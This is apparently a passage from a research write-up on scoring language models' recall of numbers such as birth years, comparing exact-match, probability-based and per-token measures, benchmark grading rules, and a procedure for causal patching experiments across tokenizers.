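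Moayeri and colleagues show one answer that was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten, but a single case among 44,500 questions could be a coincidence. Confusing units can also produce such an error. Share prices may be an example of this confusion. GPT-4o's prices for Apple were 35% too low on average, while those for Meta were within 0.4%. Apple split its shares several times in the period and Meta never did, so GPT-4o may have remembered prices that data providers had adjusted for the splits.

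## How should recall of a number be measured?

Researchers can score the number a model writes or the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of the correct number. The written number is what a user would see. The probabilities show how close the model came to producing the correct number and which digits were uncertain.

The table applies six measures to an example with invented probabilities. A model with Llama 3's tokenizer has to give Albert Einstein's birth year, 1879. It assigns 187 a probability of 0.9. After 187, it assigns 9 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.05. The base rates are 0.05 for 187 and 0.1 for 9 after 187.

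| Measure | Result for Einstein | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Correct | Whether the whole answer is right |
| Distance from the true value | 0 years | How large the error is |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.63 | How strongly the model favours the answer |
| Probability among candidates (1875 and 1879) | 0.93 | Whether the model prefers the answer to its rivals |
| Accuracy at each position, with teacher forcing | Correct, correct | Which tokens the model can predict |
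| Information gained over the base rate | 4.2 bits, 2.8 bits | How much each token shows about knowledge of the person |

### Scoring the written number

Exact match is the simplest measure:

exact match = answers that are right in full / questions asked.

A model cannot score well on exact match by knowing only the century or the decade. However, *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that exact match can reject a correct answer because of its format or wording, so researchers should remove commas from numbers and convert dates to one format before comparing. Exact match also treats all errors alike. If the question is Einstein's birth year, 1879, then 1878 and 1632 are equally wrong.

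Distance separates those two errors. For years, it is the difference between the answer a and the true value b. For populations, which range from hundreds to billions, a ratio works better:

distance in years = |a − b|, distance in scale = |log₁₀(a / b)|.

On the second measure, an answer that is twice or half the true value scores 0.3, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten scores 1. But distance can't distinguish remembering from estimating, since a remembered number with an extra zero scores worse than a rough guess. A few huge errors can also dominate an average, so the median is safer.

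### How SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified grade dates and numbers

Dates and numbers make up nearly half of the answers in SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) classified 32.8% of the answers as dates and 15.3% as numbers. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

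A question about a date must specify whether the answer should be a year or a full date, and the response must contain everything in the reference answer that the question asks for. For numbers, the grader's instructions require a response to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is 120k, then 115k and 124k are correct because they round to 120k, and 113k is incorrect. But another example in the same instructions breaks this rule by counting 1.75 as correct for a height of 1.73 m.

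In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and corrected many of its answers. Some reference dates, for instance, were more or less precise than the question required. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI's page about its runs of the new benchmark, 22% of the answers are dates and 19% are numbers.

Haas and colleagues also replaced the rule about significant figures with a range of acceptable values for each numeric question:

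| Type of number | Accepted error | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | None | 89 |
| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Very large quantities, generally above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |

Another 16 answers were codes, identifiers or errors and were left out. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also uses ranges, and accepts 203 to 206 °C for a boiling point of 206 °C.

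Ranges are fair when sources disagree or a close answer is good enough, but they make the benchmark less useful for studying memory. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the correct answer is 8,282, but the new grader also accepts 8,333, which shares only the first digit. The grading instructions for both benchmarks include no margin for dates. A grader would typically accept 1,875 for a count of 1,879, but not 1875 for Einstein's birth year, 1879. Anyone using these benchmarks to study recall should keep the models' numerical answers as well as the grades, so that they can check the final digits.

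Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. Epoch AI found that, when not told to guess, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models to give their best guess, and the average refusal rate across the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction produces more digits to analyse, but more of them will be estimates.

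### Scoring the probability of the answer

The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which for Einstein is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Unlike exact match, this measure can detect when a correct year has a high probability but the model doesn't write it. The probability that the number ends after the last digit matters in Qwen but not in Llama 3, because Llama 3's tokenizer would split 18790 into 187 and 90.

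Measuring recall by the probability of the correct number is sensitive to format. A model might divide its probability between 1228423 and 1,228,423, so that neither looks likely. Researchers can add up the probabilities of the different formats or show the model examples of the format they want.

When a company does not provide token probabilities for its model, researchers can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that more frequent answers were more often correct.

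Some studies average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) does this so that longer answers don't score lower just for having more tokens. With numbers, averaging favours models whose tokenizers split them into more tokens. If two models each give 1879 a probability of 0.63, the one that splits the year into two tokens scores 0.79 per token, and the one that splits it into four scores 0.89.

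Another option is to compare the answer with a set of candidates C in the same format:

P(answer among candidates) = P(answer) / sum of P(c) over every c in C.

If the candidates are 1875 and 1879, Einstein's birth year, 1879, scores 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.045) = 0.93. The score depends on which wrong years are included, and almost any model would give 1879 a higher probability than 1679.

The ratio can also stay high when a patch has ruined the model's output. If both probabilities fell to a hundredth of their original values, the score would still be 0.93, but the model would almost never write either year. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this by counting a change of answer only if the two candidates still have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

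For birth years, a researcher can measure the probability of every year in a century. In both Llama 3 and Qwen, this takes only ten runs, one per decade, because each run gives the probabilities of all ten final digits. The results also show the total probability of the century and how far the model's other likely answers are from the true year.

### Scoring each position

Teacher forcing gives an accuracy for each token aᵢ of the answer to a question q:

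accuracy at position i = share of questions for which aᵢ is the model's top choice after q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁.

This shows where the model fails, but the positions are not equally difficult. Comparing each probability with the base rate b corrects for this:

gain at position i = log₂ [P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) / b(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)].

For Einstein, the first token gains log₂(0.9 / 0.05) = 4.2 bits and the second gains log₂(0.7 / 0.1) = 2.8 bits, for a total of 7.0 bits. If both tokens had a probability of 1, they would gain the maximum of 4.3 and 3.3 bits. A model that splits numbers into single digits would have the same 7.0-bit total if its overall probability and base rate for 1879 were the same. The total gain is therefore suitable for comparing models with different tokenizers.

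The choice of base rate matters most for the leading digits. If the comparison group were physicists of Einstein's time, the base rate for 187 might be 0.3, and the first gain would fall from 4.2 to 1.6 bits. The base rate for the last digit, however, would stay near 0.1, so a gain there is better evidence of memory for an exact year. Gains can also be negative. A model that gave the correct last digit a probability of 0.01 would score −3.3 bits, so a few confident mistakes can pull down the average.

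Research on how models learn facts already measures all the tokens of an answer. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies similar to those of Allen-Zhu and Li. They tested the models on new wordings of each person's facts and added up the surprisal of every token in each fact. They did not divide this sum by the number of tokens, because they wanted to compare it with the entropy of the possible values.

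A model that has learned nothing about individuals cannot get its average loss below this entropy, which is about 16.2 bits for a birth date in their data. During training, the average loss over all six types of fact fell to this baseline, stayed there for a while, and fell further only when the models began to learn facts about individuals. The baseline minus the loss is the average total gain per fact.

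Zucchet and colleagues also counted a fact as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly. But their totals combine birth dates with five other kinds of fact, so they do not show whether the models learned the month, day and year at the same time. They studied the models' attention to names only at the first token of each fact. For a date that begins with the month, this leaves out the day and the year, which are independent of the month in their data.

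### What teacher forcing hides

With teacher forcing, a model can score well on later digits that it would rarely reach by itself. Suppose the correct year is 1879, and a model assigns 187 a probability of 0.01 but assigns 9 a probability of 0.9 once 187 is in the text. It gets the last token right, but the probability that it writes 1879 is 0.009.

In their cueing experiments, Sok and colleagues sometimes supplied a correct first token that had ranked below the model's top thousand choices. The model would almost never have written that token itself, but when given it, the model completed the answer correctly in up to a third of cases.

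Earlier tokens can also make later ones easier to predict for reasons unrelated to recall. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 predicted the later parts of passages better than the earlier parts, although the passages introduced new facts throughout and the model had not yet learned any of them.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices inflate scores. They edited Llama 3 8B to correct its answers to factual questions, then scored the results in several ways. The table adds one change at a time.

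| How the researchers scored the edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens correct, with teacher forcing | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Share of tokens correct, with the model writing the answer itself | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Share of whole answers correct | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| The same, without cutting the output to the length of the true answer | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last change made the largest difference because the edited models often wrote a correct answer and then continued with repetition or errors. Cutting the output could also hide serious errors in numbers. Akhisar's population, 173026, is two tokens in Llama 3. If a model wrote 1730260, the first two tokens would be correct, and the cut would remove the extra zero.

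Per-token scores have a similar problem, because the partial credit for a wrong answer depends on the tokenizer. If someone was born in 1875 and the model answers 1879, one of two tokens is right in Llama 3, and three of four are right in Qwen, where each digit is a token. These counts exclude any token for a space before the year.

Despite these problems, teacher forcing is still the simplest way to test a later digit with the earlier ones held constant. Researchers should report teacher-forced accuracy alongside the accuracy of answers that the model writes itself. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two methods to save computation. It first uses teacher forcing to find passages that a model may have memorized, then keeps only those that the model can reproduce closely from the preceding text.

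### Comparing Einstein with Jung

Einstein's birth year (1879) and Carl Jung's (1875) both start with the token 187, so the difference in their log-probabilities at the first token is always zero. To get a useful contrast, a researcher can add 187 after both questions and compare the log-probabilities of 9 and 5 as the next token.

In the invented example, the contrast in Einstein's run is log₂(0.7 / 0.05) = 3.8 bits. If Jung's run gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 9 a probability of 0.05, its contrast is −3.8 bits. The researcher then copies a hidden state from Einstein's run into Jung's, at a position before the last digit. If 9 and 5 become equally likely, the contrast is 0, so the patch has moved it halfway from Jung's original value to Einstein's.

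Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, used this kind of score for models that read numbers from bar charts. They added the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each complete answer, specifically to avoid reducing a number to its first token. With M as the difference between the two answers' totals, the effect of a patch is

R = (M patched − M Jung) / (M Einstein − M Jung),

where names from the present example replace their original and altered charts. R is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it closes the whole gap. Because 187 contributes equally to both totals, it cancels out, and M equals the contrast at the last digit. Whole-answer scoring therefore handles shared prefixes automatically, and it also works for pairs such as 1875 and 1906, whose first tokens differ.

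### A procedure for causal experiments

1. **Choose matched pairs.** The model should write both full answers correctly without help. Both names should have the same number of tokens, and so should both answers, so that each position has the same role in the two runs. Niu and colleagues matched the words they replaced in this way. The pairs should include people born in the same decade, in different decades and in different centuries.
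2. **Report every position.** Researchers should give the gain and the effect of each patch separately for the decade and the last digit, along with the score for the whole answer. A large effect on the decade could otherwise hide the absence of any effect on the last digit.
3. **Patch one position at a time.** Useful positions include the end of the name, the position that predicts 187 and the position of 187 itself. This can help to separate planning, fresh lookup and prefix completion. A patch at 187 in the top layer will always change the last digit, because the model predicts the digit from there, so the earliest layer that works is more informative.
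4. **Test whether the same components matter at each position.** An attention head might help with the decade but not the last digit, or have opposite effects on the two. In a name-completion task with GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues ranked connections by importance. When they let effects at different positions cancel out, 17% of the top 1% of connections changed. Using different samples of the data changed only 4%.
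5. **Repeat the experiment with a second tokenizer.** A result that appears in both Llama 3 and Qwen is less likely to be a side effect of where the digits split.

Work on arithmetic provides a precedent for the last step. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looked for separate processing of each digit in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, whose tokens can hold several digits, and then found a similar pattern in Gemma 2, which uses single digits. These models also differ in training and design, so a difference between them would not necessarily come from the tokenizer. The fourteen models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with different tokenizers would allow a cleaner comparison, if they can recall enough birth years.

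Splitting the text differently for a single model takes fewer resources, but the results are harder to interpret. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that breaking questions into single characters lowered accuracy on facts from Wikidata by 9 points in Qwen 2.5 7B, 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and 32 in OLMo 2 7B. A change in numeric recall might therefore come from the unfamiliar input.

### Costs and when the first token is enough

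Nearly all research on models' internal mechanisms uses tasks with one-token outputs, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). The paper describes two ways to extend patching to longer answers. Next-token patching uses teacher forcing and adds up how much the patch changes the model's predictions at each position. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of complete sequences, including those that begin with a wrong token. Doing this exactly usually takes too much computation, but for years within one century, the ten runs described earlier would cover every possible answer.

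Studying the later digits takes more compute, mainly because there are more positions to patch. Testing k components on n questions takes about n × k runs, and testing each component at three positions triples that. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once, takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per question. A researcher could use it to find the components that seem most important and then check those with real patches.

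Checking the first token is enough to measure recall when that token contains the whole number, as it does for elevations below 1,000 metres in Llama 3 or most twentieth-century years in GPT-2. Researchers still have to confirm that no more digits follow. The first token is also enough for studying recall of birth decades, if it includes the decade and the results describe only the decade.

For longer answers, first-token accuracy is a reasonable substitute for exact match if models that get the first token right nearly always get the rest right too. *Reason to Rote* (2025) supports its focus on the first token with evidence from Allen-Zhu and Li that models predict the first tokens of names about as accurately as the full names. Researchers can check this on their own data by comparing first-token accuracy with exact match. For birth years in Llama 3, the two measures will agree only if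 the model also predicts the last digit correctly, so a study has to measure accuracy on that digit to justify scoring only the first token.
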